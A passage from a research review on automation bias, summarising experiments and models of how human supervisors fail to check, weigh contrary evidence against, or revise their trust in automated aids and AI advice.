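| No earlier failure | 6 | 3 |
| One earlier failure | 0 | 2 |

Seeing the aid fail once reduced errors from nine in 44 to two in 44. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no detectable difference. People who had never seen the aid fail made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, but the groups were too small for that to mean much.

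In the longer sessions, the researchers compared participants' trust in the aid with how thoroughly they checked it. People who had not seen a failure increasingly trusted the aid over the first three half-hour blocks, and it then failed at the end of the fourth. Trust dropped sharply among those who saw a failure at the start and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. They opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings over the session, while the others opened 92.0 per cent, and neither group's checking changed significantly from block to block.

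Manzey and colleagues expected a self-reinforcing loop in which correct diagnoses would raise trust, higher trust would reduce checking, and people would check even less because nothing went wrong. Trust rose considerably, as expected, but there was no matching fall in checking of the necessary readings. The effect of the early failure fits the idea that believing in a system's accuracy makes people look for less contrary evidence, but the stable checking afterwards fits it less well.

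Besides lowering trust, an early failure gives participants practice in recognising a wrong diagnosis and may make them suspect that the experimenters have planted another. This could explain why they kept checking after their trust had recovered. It is also why some researchers recommend letting people experience failures during training.

These sessions lasted about two hours, but Manzey and colleagues note that such effects usually develop over months or years at work. A supervisor who has seen thousands of correct outputs may check less than any of these students did. A 1998 simulation cited by Jovchevski and colleagues points in this direction, since experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones. However, the two groups also differ in ways other than how many correct outputs they have seen.

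### Failing to check a system one doubts

People can also neglect to check a system they consider fairly unreliable. The students in Skitka's flight simulation thought their aid had announced about 81 per cent of events, when it had announced 94 per cent. They underestimated the accuracy of its recommendations by a similar amount. Their belief that the aid missed nearly one event in five gave them good reason to watch the gauges, yet they still overlooked many of the events it failed to announce.

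Their errors were more closely related to two other attitudes. Students made more errors if they believed that following the aid made their responses more accurate (correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors) or felt the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring (0.44 and 0.66). They answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining behaviour they had already noticed in themselves. Still, a supervisor could stop watching because they regard watching as the system's job, even if they think the system does it imperfectly.

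Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two explanations of automation bias. On the "cognitive-heuristic" account, people follow the system's output to save effort and need no special faith in machines. On the "overtrust" account, they follow it because they think the system is more capable than it is. Jovchevski and colleagues also summarise earlier work by Skitka, in which belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people would follow a recommendation that contradicted other information, when all the information was easy to see. When it was harder to obtain, this belief mattered much less, and Skitka thought vigilance and effort mattered more. If this pattern is general, belief in the system may affect how people use the evidence in front of them more than whether they look for other evidence.

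People save effort even when no other task competes for their attention. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found automation bias in single tasks such as reading electrocardiograms with computer support. They also describe an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with an electronic system. In simple cases, incorrect advice increased omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent, compared with no advice. This was partly because students looked at less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong.

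### Cues that pilots remembered but never had

Supervisors' own accounts of what they checked are unreliable. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator with computerised displays and gave them opportunities to make omission and commission errors. One of these opportunities was a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down, although they later said the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

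Errors in the pilots' memories hid this inconsistency. Mosier and colleagues report that, when describing how they had made their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been present. A pilot who remembers other signs of a fire can sincerely believe that they confirmed the warning before acting on it.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulation in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75 per cent shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of those who used a traditional checklist.

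The false memories could have arisen in several ways. The warning may have led pilots to mistake an ordinary vibration or instrument reading for a sign of fire while they were flying, in which case the false cue could have contributed to the decision. Or they may have perceived nothing unusual and later filled the gap with what normally accompanies an engine fire. This would be biased memory, similar to that of the people in Deanna Kuhn's research who recalled their evidence as fitting their theories. Or they may have been constructing a justification, since they knew that a competent pilot does not shut down an engine because of one message, and someone had just asked them why they did. In the last two cases, the false cue came after the decision and could not have caused it.

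Because the pilots gave these accounts after the event, the finding cannot show which explanation is right. The life-support experiment comes closer because participants answered questions immediately after deciding, which left little time for their memories to change. But they had also just committed themselves to an answer and may have wanted their evidence to support it. A better test would freeze the simulation after the warning and before the pilot acts, and ask which cues are present. If pilots then reported nonexistent signs of fire, they could not be justifying a shutdown they had not yet made.

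An accident investigator should be cautious when a supervisor reports having cross-checked the system's output and found that everything agreed, because the supervisor may be honest but mistaken. The supervisor may also learn the wrong lesson, since they will remember a case in which independent evidence seemed to support the system.

Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, which had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation also double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. This comparison came from an analysis after the experiment, so it may only show that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

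### Negligence and the duty to exercise judgment

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that weak and strong automation bias are wrong in different ways. Supervisors with the weak form never consult the contrary evidence, while those with the strong form knowingly go against it.

Some regard weak automation bias as a form of negligence. On this view, the supervisor intended no harm but should have known better, having had access to the evidence and a professional duty to look at it. When lives are at stake, failing to look exposes other people to a risk that the supervisor could have avoided.

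Jovchevski and colleagues think strong automation bias involves "epistemic deference", which means treating another agent's judgment as more credible than one's own just because it comes from that agent. Organisations keep a person in charge of high-stakes decisions so that someone will consider the facts of each case and treat the system's output as open to challenge. After accepting a wrong output, a supervisor might say, "There was evidence that the output was wrong, but the system has generally been reliable." Jovchevski and colleagues consider this answer inadequate by itself, because it cites the system's record instead of the facts of the case. They consider the resulting error more troubling than the same error made by a machine with full authority to decide.

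Jovchevski and colleagues partly accept the objection that a system's reliability is itself evidence about the case, as the Bayesian benchmark assumes. They say that deference can be rational, and that a supervisor may follow the output after reflecting critically on the decision. The duty they describe is therefore a duty to deliberate, whatever answer the supervisor reaches. A supervisor who keeps the label has fulfilled it if they considered the civil code and concluded that the label is still probably right, but not if they kept it out of habit.

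The four life-support participants who consulted all the necessary evidence but apparently did not notice the contradiction fit neither of the categories that Jovchevski and colleagues define. Weak bias requires leaving some of the necessary evidence unconsulted, and strong bias requires being aware of the contradiction. Their error still counts as automation bias because the contrary evidence was accessible, as shown by the 77 people with the same training who rejected the diagnosis.

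One solution is to define weak automation bias as being unaware of the contrary evidence, whether or not the person looked at it. The four would then fit the definition, but it would be harder to call them negligent, because they had opened every reading that a complete check required. They failed to pay enough attention, and people are poor judges of their own attention. They are still partly to blame, just as a driver who glances in the mirror and pulls out in front of a cyclist is to blame for not seeing the cyclist. But if an employer makes someone carry out hundreds of checks that almost always agree with the system, the employer shares the responsibility when the person stops taking in the results.

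The argument about deference fits these participants even less well because, as far as they knew, their own judgment and the aid's agreed. Someone who remembered a standard nitrogen flow would defend the decision by saying that they had checked the flow and it was normal, not that they had trusted the aid over the readings. They would honestly be giving a reason about the case, but the reason would be false.

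These participants failed in their duty to exercise judgment, because they approved a diagnosis without really assessing it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that this duty also applies to some extent to weak automation bias. But telling these participants to stop deferring would have made little sense to them, since they believed they had checked for themselves. From the click log alone, the researchers would have concluded that five people in the second experiment had seen the contrary evidence and deferred to the aid anyway. After the researchers asked them what they had seen, only one still fit that description.

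## How contrary evidence is weighed once it has been seen

The readings in the life-support experiments were hard to dispute, but most evidence is more open to interpretation. The best-known experiment on how people interpret such evidence involved no machines.

### Evidence on the death penalty

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) tested whether people judge evidence more harshly when it contradicts their opinions. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 firm supporters of capital punishment and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and one finding that it does not. For each study, students first saw only the result and reported how far it had changed their views. They then read about the method and some criticisms, rated the study, and again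 reported any change in their views.

Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the averages in an appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* All the scales ran from −8 to 8. A positive change in attitude is a move towards favouring capital punishment.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
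| Change after the bare result: deterrence | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Change after the bare result: no deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Change after method and criticisms: deterrence | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Change after method and criticisms: no deterrence | 0.7 | −0.8 |

Student supporters and opponents of capital punishment each gave a better rating to the study that agreed with them. But when they had read only a study's result, both groups shifted their views towards that result. Supporters who read that capital punishment had not deterred murder said they had become slightly less favourable to capital punishment. After reading the study's method and the criticisms of it, they said the same study had made them more favourable. If supervisors behave similarly, a civil transponder code shown alone may change their views more than one shown with a reminder of how often transponders fail.

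Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, work harder to refute them, and so judge them weaker. In the life-support experiments, participants who missed the aid's error spent no extra time on the readings that contradicted the aid. If dismissing evidence usually takes effort, this fits inattention better than dismissal. But people have less to dispute in a gauge reading than in an argument about social policy, so they might dismiss it faster.

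The main challenge to Lord and colleagues is to their further claim that mixed evidence drives the two sides apart. They relied on students' own reports of how their attitudes had changed, and every student saw both studies, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got much the same ratings and self-reports. They also randomly assigned other participants to different combinations of studies, and measured everyone's support for capital punishment at the end.

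According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, each study that found no deterrence lowered supporters' approval of capital punishment by 0.326 scale points. A study that supported their view raised it by only 0.015, perhaps because firm supporters had little room to become firmer. Opponents' approval barely changed in response to either kind of study. People can therefore rate a contrary study as poor and still shift their views towards its conclusion.

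Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, likewise concluded that people only occasionally become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. A later experiment, *Confronting core issues*, used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's most deeply held political position. Participants hardened their views only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

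Even the quality ratings are ambiguous evidence of bias. Someone with good reason to believe that capital punishment deters murder also has some reason to doubt a study that found otherwise. A rating cannot show whether they then counted their prior belief twice. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue that two groups' opinions can move further apart even if both groups evaluate the evidence without bias.

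For supervision, the more realistic worry is that people move in the right direction after a contrary observation, but not far enough.

### Twenty minutes of online research

The 106 freelancers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues had to find their own evidence. Each worked through 48 questions with two possible answers, and gave a probability for each answer before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without help from other AI models. The researchers told them that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12.

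On those 12 questions, participants became more confident in the wrong answer during their research. They did respond to the truth to some extent, since their odds on the AI's answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right. (This figure is for the half of participants who worked without a list of AI-written research questions. The list did not improve accuracy overall.)

Participants with the list got 73 per cent of the questions right, and those without it got 74 per cent. Accepting every AI answer would have given them 75 per cent. An extended version of the paper adds a group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73 per cent, but their scores varied far more than those of the 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers. Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106, while two others scored only 50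 and 58 per cent. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but this is what one would expect if seeing the AI's answers moved both strong and weak researchers closer to the AI's own score. It also suggests that a skilled searcher could answer most of these questions correctly.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, which they describe as confirmation bias. Working out what an unbiased researcher would do helps to assess that interpretation.

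Suppose that 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 40 per cent of wrong answers and, because some web pages mislead, for 10 per cent of right ones. Finding no contradiction is modest evidence for the answer, since it happens with 90 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones. Someone who initially gives the answer a 0.75 probability of being right should raise that to 0.82 after finding no contradiction and lower it to 0.43 after finding one. When the answer is wrong, six in ten unbiased researchers will therefore become more confident in it.

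The average change in confidence is more informative than the number of people whose confidence rises. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log odds, the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by a given number always produces the same change. In the example, finding nothing adds 0.41 to the log odds and finding a contradiction subtracts 1.39. The average change for wrong answers is 0.6 × 0.41 − 0.4 × 1.39, or −0.31. The result varies with the percentages, but it is never above zero for someone who knows how often research finds contradictions for right and for wrong answers.

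In the experiment, participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose. Unless the 12 questions were an unlucky selection, participants gave too much weight to what they found or failed to find. This departs from the Bayesian benchmark, but it is not necessarily selective evaluation. Suppose research exposes only 12 per cent of wrong answers. Finding nothing is then very weak evidence that an answer is right, but someone who thinks research exposes 40 per cent will raise their confidence from 0.75 to 0.82. This person has overestimated how well their search detects errors, and might do the same with an answer they had no reason to favour.

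Many participants probably never saw a contradiction that they could have discounted. One who accepted a wrong answer about hearsay wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another could not follow the legal material and leaned towards the AI because it was usually right, which is a reason to stay at 0.75 but not to go higher. Experts reviewed the research questions that the AI suggested for the 12 wrong answers, and thought only 39 per cent of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert to the truth.

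A wrong answer can also contain many true statements. In one Lojban question, participants had to choose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The AI explained the opening words, which were the same in both translations, and then the verbs, which differed. Participants who checked the AI's account of the opening words would find it correct, but this gave them no reason to prefer either translation. Recchia and colleagues suspect that such checks made participants more confident anyway, which would be an error in weighing evidence.

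The instructions may have encouraged this. The researchers told the 67 people in the first wave to spend any leftover time verifying specific claims in the AI's answer. The 39 people in the second wave did not get this instruction, and they could also earn $15 for each correct answer. Their confidence in wrong answers rose too, so the instruction cannot be the whole explanation.

The study did not measure how much weight participants gave to individual pieces of evidence, but participants recorded their screens. Researchers could use those recordings to find when participants opened a page that contradicted the AI, and compare those participants' final probabilities with everyone else's.

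### Attitudes to AI

Everyone in that experiment received the same description of the AI's accuracy. Other researchers have compared people who think well of AI with people who don't, or have tried to build up an AI's credibility before it makes mistakes.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions, but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The relevant table was on the same screen, so the contrary evidence was in plain view. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey.

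Workers with more favourable attitudes to AI accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate overall. They stated their attitudes in advance, so they could not have adjusted them to fit their performance. But approving of AI in general is not the same as believing it is accurate, and people who approve of AI may differ from sceptics in other ways that affect how they check a table.

The sceptics' higher accuracy does not show that they weighed the tables better, because they also rejected more of the correct figures. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. A worker who became more willing to reject any figure would gain on those four tables and lose on the other three. With a system that errs once in twenty cases, the same willingness would do more harm than good.

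Beck and colleagues also tried to influence workers' opinions of the AI directly. The first three figures were all correct for a random half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. The last seven figures were the same for everyone, and the two groups performed almost identically on them. This counts against the idea that early experience with a system makes people evaluate later evidence selectively.

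This result is weak evidence against it, though, because the researchers did not measure how accurate workers thought the AI was after three tables. Workers had to spot the AI's errors themselves, and in the scored tables they caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits but only 31 per cent of those they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. Some may have accepted three wrong figures in a row and still thought well of the AI. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may have arrived with beliefs too firm for three examples to shift, or may have judged every table afresh.

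Another part of the experiment shows why acceptance is a poor measure of belief. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other half and accepted more wrong ones. A worker who notices an error but accepts the figure to avoid the typing has weighed the evidence correctly without acting on it.

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) compared guidance that participants believed came from an AI with identical guidance they believed came from people. The 295 participants saw 80 faces, half of them photographs and half computer-generated, and judged which were real. Each face came with a prediction. Half of the predictions were wrong, and each face appeared with a correct prediction for some participants and an incorrect one for others.

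Participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 incorrect ones, regardless of who had supposedly made them. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was right, but participants' own ability to classify the faces could also explain the difference. In an earlier study, people without guidance classified faces correctly 67 per cent of the time. Someone equally accurate who ignored the predictions would agree with about 26.8 correct ones and 13.2 incorrect ones. Participants agreed with 3.5 more correct predictions and 4.1 more incorrect ones than that, so the guidance seems to have increased agreement by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

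Among participants who received AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. The relationship was not significant among those who received human guidance, as one would expect if trust in AI led people to neglect the face in front of them. But significance in only one group does not establish that the groups differ. Participants also completed the attitude questionnaire after judging the faces, so the task may have influenced their answers.

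Participants' reports of how much they relied on the guidance were no more accurate here than in the cockpit. Those who said they had always used it agreed with it on an average of 49.7 out of 80 faces.

### A run of correct suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard BI-RADS categories, which express how suspicious an image looks. A purported AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

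| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are large differences among professionals doing a familiar task, but much of the pattern could come from reasonable people whom the researchers had misled about the AI. After ten correct suggestions, someone with no earlier opinion of the AI's accuracy could estimate it at 11/12, or 92 per cent. Suppose that the radiologist's own reading is right 80 per cent of the time, that the radiologist and the AI err independently, and that there are only two categories. If the AI were 92 per cent accurate, it would be right in 73 per cent of disagreements by the benchmark formula, so the radiologist should follow it. In the next 40 cases, the AI was right only 70 per cent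 of the time, which lowers the figure for disagreements to 37 per cent. A radiologist who followed it could have been weighing the mammogram properly while overestimating the AI's accuracy.

The effect of experience fits this explanation too, because a more accurate reader has better reason to overrule the AI. But BI-RADS has more than two categories, and the radiologist's and the AI's errors might not be independent, because both were supposedly judging the same image. The radiologists' accuracy without the AI is also unknown, since the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging, that they had not compared reading with and without it. All the radiologists started with the ten correct suggestions, so the effect of those suggestions is unknown as well.

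*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71 per cent without prompts and 39 per cent with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, with prompts, the readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. At least part of the drop in detection therefore arose before the readers weighed the evidence.

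Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. Together with the face experiment, this suggests that people may follow bad advice without any special faith in machines. Sánchez cautions that an AI wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far less accurate than those in clinical use, so the mammography figures do not indicate how often radiologists are misled in routine screening.

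### An experiment that would isolate selective evaluation

To find out whether belief in a system makes people discount evidence against it, an experimenter would have to hold the evidence fixed and vary only the belief. On the warship, this could work as follows:

1. Participants learn how often transponder replies are right, and that a reply is no likelier to be wrong when the system is wrong. They then state how reliable they think the replies are.
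2. The experimenter randomly tells half of them that the system is right 95 per cent of the time and the other half that it is right 70 per cent of the time, and asks how accurate they believe it to be.
3. Everyone sees the same hostile label and gives a probability that it is correct.
4. Everyone sees the same civil code, reports what it showed, and gives the probability again.

Suppose that the transponder is right 80 per cent of the time and that hostile and civil aircraft are equally common. When the transponder code contradicts the system, participants who believe the system is 95 per cent accurate should lower their confidence in its classification from 95 to 83 per cent. Those who believe it is 70 per cent accurate should lower theirs from 70 to 37 per cent. The drops are 12 and 33 percentage points, although both groups have given the code the same weight. An experimenter who compared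 percentage points would wrongly conclude that people who trusted the system had resisted the evidence.

The comparison has to be in odds, which the code should divide by four in both groups. If s is the reliability of the reply, the weight w that a participant gives to it follows from

fall in log odds = w × log(s/(1 − s))

A participant who follows the benchmark has a w of 1. One who treats the reply as only 60 per cent reliable goes from 0.95 to 0.93, which gives a w of about 0.29. A lower w among people who believe the system is more accurate would indicate selective evaluation.

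A low w in both groups could mean that people respond too little to any evidence. To check this, the experimenter would show other participants a reply that agrees with the label and calculate the weight they give it. If evaluation is selective, agreeing replies will receive more weight than equally reliable contrary ones. A further group could start from 0.95 for a reason unrelated to the system, such as learning that 19 of every 20 aircraft in the area are hostile. If these participants discount the civil code just as much, people are protecting a strong belief regardless of whether it came from a machine.

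A single response from each participant would also fail to reveal whether people return to full confidence after each contrary observation. Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked for the enemy's most likely avenue of approach and their confidence in that answer. The analysts then reconsidered after each of several intelligence updates, which mixed reports supporting their first decision with reports contradicting it. This format could reveal such a return to full confidence. In a supervision experiment, the first assessment would come from the system, and the experimenter would state the reliability of each report so that the benchmark could be calculated at every step.

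Several existing experiments contain parts of this design.

| Experiment | Same observation for everyone | Different levels of believed accuracy | Probabilities before and after the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka's written engine-fire scenario | Yes | Yes, through stated reliabilities | No, only a choice of engine |
| Beck and colleagues | Yes | Attempted, through the first three figures | No, only acceptance or rejection |
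| Pearson and colleagues | Yes | No, only different sources | No, only confidence afterwards |
| Recchia and colleagues | No, participants did their own research | No | Yes |

Among the experiments with supposed AI output, the one by Beck and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of how people weigh contrary evidence, because they randomised early experience and kept the later tables constant. Pearson and colleagues propose a follow-up that would come closer still. Its predictions would carry different accuracy figures, and some with high figures would contradict the face on the screen. The students in Skitka's scenario had all the information in front of them when they chose, so they could not settle on the computer's answer first. The scenario would become a direct test if students saw the computer's report, gave a probability, and only then saw the gauges.

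## Why a system's errors may not lower belief in it

If a supervisor thinks a system is right 95 per cent of the time, but in current conditions it is right only 70 per cent of the time, the system will make six times as many errors as the supervisor expects. Those errors may still not correct the belief before it does much harm, because people put some errors down to bad luck and never find out about others.

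### How one error changes an estimate

*Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* (Leong and Zaki, 2017) models how people learn whether an advisor is any good. A person starts with a prior, a probability distribution over how accurate the advisor might be, and updates it after learning whether each prediction was right. Leong and Zaki compared two ways of making this update.

In ordinary Bayesian learning, an error lowers a supervisor's estimate of a system's accuracy. Suppose the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.75 to the system being right 90 per cent of the time and 0.25 to it being right 50 per cent of the time. The estimated accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80. The system then makes an error, which has probability 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second. The probabilities of the two hypotheses are now proportional to 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.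 Dividing each by their sum gives 0.375 and 0.625, and the estimate falls to 0.65.

In the second version, a person who expects the advisor to be right treats an error as partly a success:

b = |estimated accuracy − 0.5|

probability used for an error = b × P(success) + (1 − b) × P(error)

With an estimate of 0.80, b is 0.30. The probability used for an error by the better system is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.34, while for the worse system it stays at 0.5. The beliefs become 0.67 and 0.33, and the estimate falls to 0.77, a drop of three percentage points when it should have fallen by 15.

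The biased learner still gives successes full credit. If the next output is correct, the unbiased learner's estimate rises to 0.71 and the biased learner's to 0.81, which is higher than before the error. A system that is right half the time can therefore gain in reputation. In this example, a biased learner who starts above about 0.72 will on average drift towards certainty that such a system is 90 per cent accurate, while one who starts lower will drift towards the truth. An unbiased learner gets to the truth from either starting point. (The rule also works in reverse, so someone who expects an advisor to be wrong discounts successes.)

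Since b grows with the estimate, the model implies that errors count least against the most trusted systems. Suppose the warship's supervisor puts the odds at 9 to 1 that the system is still 95 per cent accurate in a crowded strait, rather than 70 per cent, and three of the next ten labels are wrong. An unbiased learner would now favour 70 per cent by nearly 3 to 1, but the biased learner would favour 95 per cent by about 60 to 1. However, this example goes well beyond the evidence for the model, because Leong and Zaki tested only advisors who were right between 25 and 75 per cent of the time.

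### Three experiments with financial advisors

In the first experiment, 26 people watched three advisors predict whether a stock would rise or fall. Participants started with no information about the advisors. For each of 108 predictions, they first bet on whether the advisor would be right, then saw the prediction and what the stock did.

| Advisor's accuracy | Bets that he would be right | Participants' final estimate of his accuracy |
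|---|---|---|
| 75% | 84% | 81% |
| 50% | 67% | 58% |
| 25% | 23% | 21% |

The figure of 67 per cent overstates participants' mistake about the middle advisor. Under the betting rule that Leong and Zaki fitted to the data, someone who believes an advisor is right about 59 per cent of the time will bet on him 67 per cent of the time. When asked, participants gave a similar estimate of 58 per cent. They were therefore eight or nine points too optimistic about an advisor who was right half the time, and they had no trouble recognising a bad one.

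The biased version of the model fitted better for 19 of the 26 participants, and the average starting estimate was 0.62. Leong and Zaki argue that lasting optimism requires both the high starting point and the bias. Their simulated unbiased learners also started optimistic, but after about 20 predictions they bet for and against the middle advisor equally often.

In the second experiment, thirty people first saw star ratings that supposedly summarised each advisor's past performance. The three-star and two-star advisors were both right half the time, but participants bet on the three-star advisor in 76 per cent of trials and on the two-star advisor in 42 per cent. After seeing each advisor make 28 predictions and then using his advice, they still estimated the three-star advisor's accuracy at 57 per cent and the two-star advisor's at 50 per cent.

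An unbiased person might do the same if they took the stars to summarise hundreds of earlier predictions, since 28 new results should do little to change a belief based on such a long record. But Leong and Zaki's fitting procedure favoured weak starting beliefs. In the unbiased version of their model, the starting belief about each of these two advisors carried only as much weight as about eight earlier results, so the study may not have tested this explanation fairly.

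In the third experiment, 86 online participants did a shorter version of the task and rated the advisors. Another 92 saw the average ratings before they began. The second group bet on the chance-level advisor in 65 per cent of trials, compared with 58 per cent in the first group, and Leong and Zaki conclude that the ratings had spread the first group's optimism. But the chance-level advisor's average rating was 2.97 on a scale from one to five, very near the middle. The second group apparently took this to mean an accuracy of about 63 per cent, so some of the optimism may have come from how they interpreted the rating. They also later rated him lower than the first group had, at 2.68. A supervisor who hears from the previous watch that the system is "pretty good" similarly has to estimate what accuracy that means.

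These advisors were photographs of men described as financial advisors. Applying the results to machines means assuming that people also expect machines to be accurate and that they excuse a machine's errors as they would a person's. The second assumption is shakier. Stock prices are partly random, so a competent advisor can be unlucky, but it is harder to blame bad luck when a machine gets a sum wrong.

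### Mistaking contrary evidence for support

The biased learner in this model gives surprising errors too little weight. An older paper, *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999), models a person who sometimes mistakes contrary evidence for supporting evidence. The person begins undecided between two hypotheses and receives a series of signals, each of which points to the true one with probability θ. Once one hypothesis seems more likely, the person misreads each conflicting signal as a supporting one with probability q. They read supporting signals correctly, apply Bayes' theorem to what they think they saw, and do not know that they are misreading anything. Unlike b, q stays the same however strong the belief becomes.

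Suppose a supervisor is judging whether a system is reliable in the strait. Each signal is right 70 per cent of the time, and the supervisor misreads half of those that conflict with their current view. They perceive three favourable signals followed by two unfavourable ones. Two of the favourable signals cancel the unfavourable ones, and the remaining one leads the supervisor to put the probability that the system is reliable at 0.70. An observer who knew about the bias would put it at 0.42, because the second and third favourable signals may have been misread. The two unfavourable signals were certainly real, since a supervisor who trusts the system never misreads a favourable signal as unfavourable.

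Rabin and Schrag prove that people with confirmation bias are overconfident on average. An exception is someone who distrusted the system for a long time and has only just begun to trust it. This person has probably misread some of the system's successes, and is likely to trust it less than the evidence warrants.

More experience does not always correct a false belief. Suppose a supervisor believes that an unreliable system is reliable. Thirty per cent of signals are favourable, and the supervisor misreads a share q of the remaining 70 per cent as favourable too. If q is above about 0.29, more than half of all signals will look favourable, and the false belief will tend to grow. Rabin and Schrag show that a person in this position may become nearly certain of the wrong answer even with unlimited evidence.

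Whether real supervisors misread that much is an empirical question, and probably depends on how clear the evidence is. *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on financial advice that supports the idea that people use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe. Supervisors would have less room to do this with a log of aircraft whose labels proved wrong than with a general impression of how the watch has gone. Rabin and Schrag expect their model to give much the same results if people instead overlook conflicting evidence, as some participants in the life-support experiments seem to have done.

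### Learning without feedback

Many supervisors rarely find out whether an output was correct. For example, if a ship's system labels an aircraft hostile and the aircraft turns away, the crew may never learn what it was.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people in this position judge an advisor by how often the advisor agrees with them. If there are two possible answers, and a supervisor with accuracy a and a system with accuracy s err independently, then

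rate of agreement = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

A supervisor who is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with a 90 per cent accurate system in 66 per cent of cases and with a 60 per cent accurate one in 54 per cent. The rate of agreement understates how accurate the better system is, but it ranks the two correctly. Agreement is a better guide to accuracy if supervisors count a disagreement heavily against the system when they are sure of their own answer and lightly when they are guessing.

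Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with 46 people who judged which of two boxes held more dots, stated their confidence, heard a virtual advisor's opinion and then answered again. Half were never told the right answers, but they also trusted the more accurate advisors more. In later experiments, the researchers made the advisors' answers depend on the participants' own. Participants without feedback then misjudged the advisors in the way the formula predicts, because an advisor who shares a person's mistakes agrees with that person and so seems accurate.

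Participants in these experiments always answered before hearing the advice, whereas supervisors usually see the system's label first. Suppose a supervisor adopts the label in half of all cases without forming a separate opinion, and judges the other half independently. This supervisor will agree with the 60 per cent accurate system 77 per cent of the time, which is more often than an independent supervisor agrees with the 90 per cent accurate one. Even a supervisor who remembers every agreement correctly may then mistake agreement produced by automation bias for evidence that the system is reliable.

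### Beliefs about an AI with three jobs

The most detailed evidence on how people revise their beliefs about a machine comes from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). In the study, 240 people did three tasks, in varying order, with a simulated AI assistant that was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel planning and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials per task, for a total of 7,200. In each trial, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the AI's answer alongside the correct one, and then stated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

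To calculate a Bayesian benchmark, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held their initial belief. Before each task, they asked each person what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Small changes imply a firm belief, equivalent to having already seen many results. For example, if a belief of 70 per cent is equivalent to having seen ten results, seven of them right, one error should lower it to 7/11, or 64 per cent.

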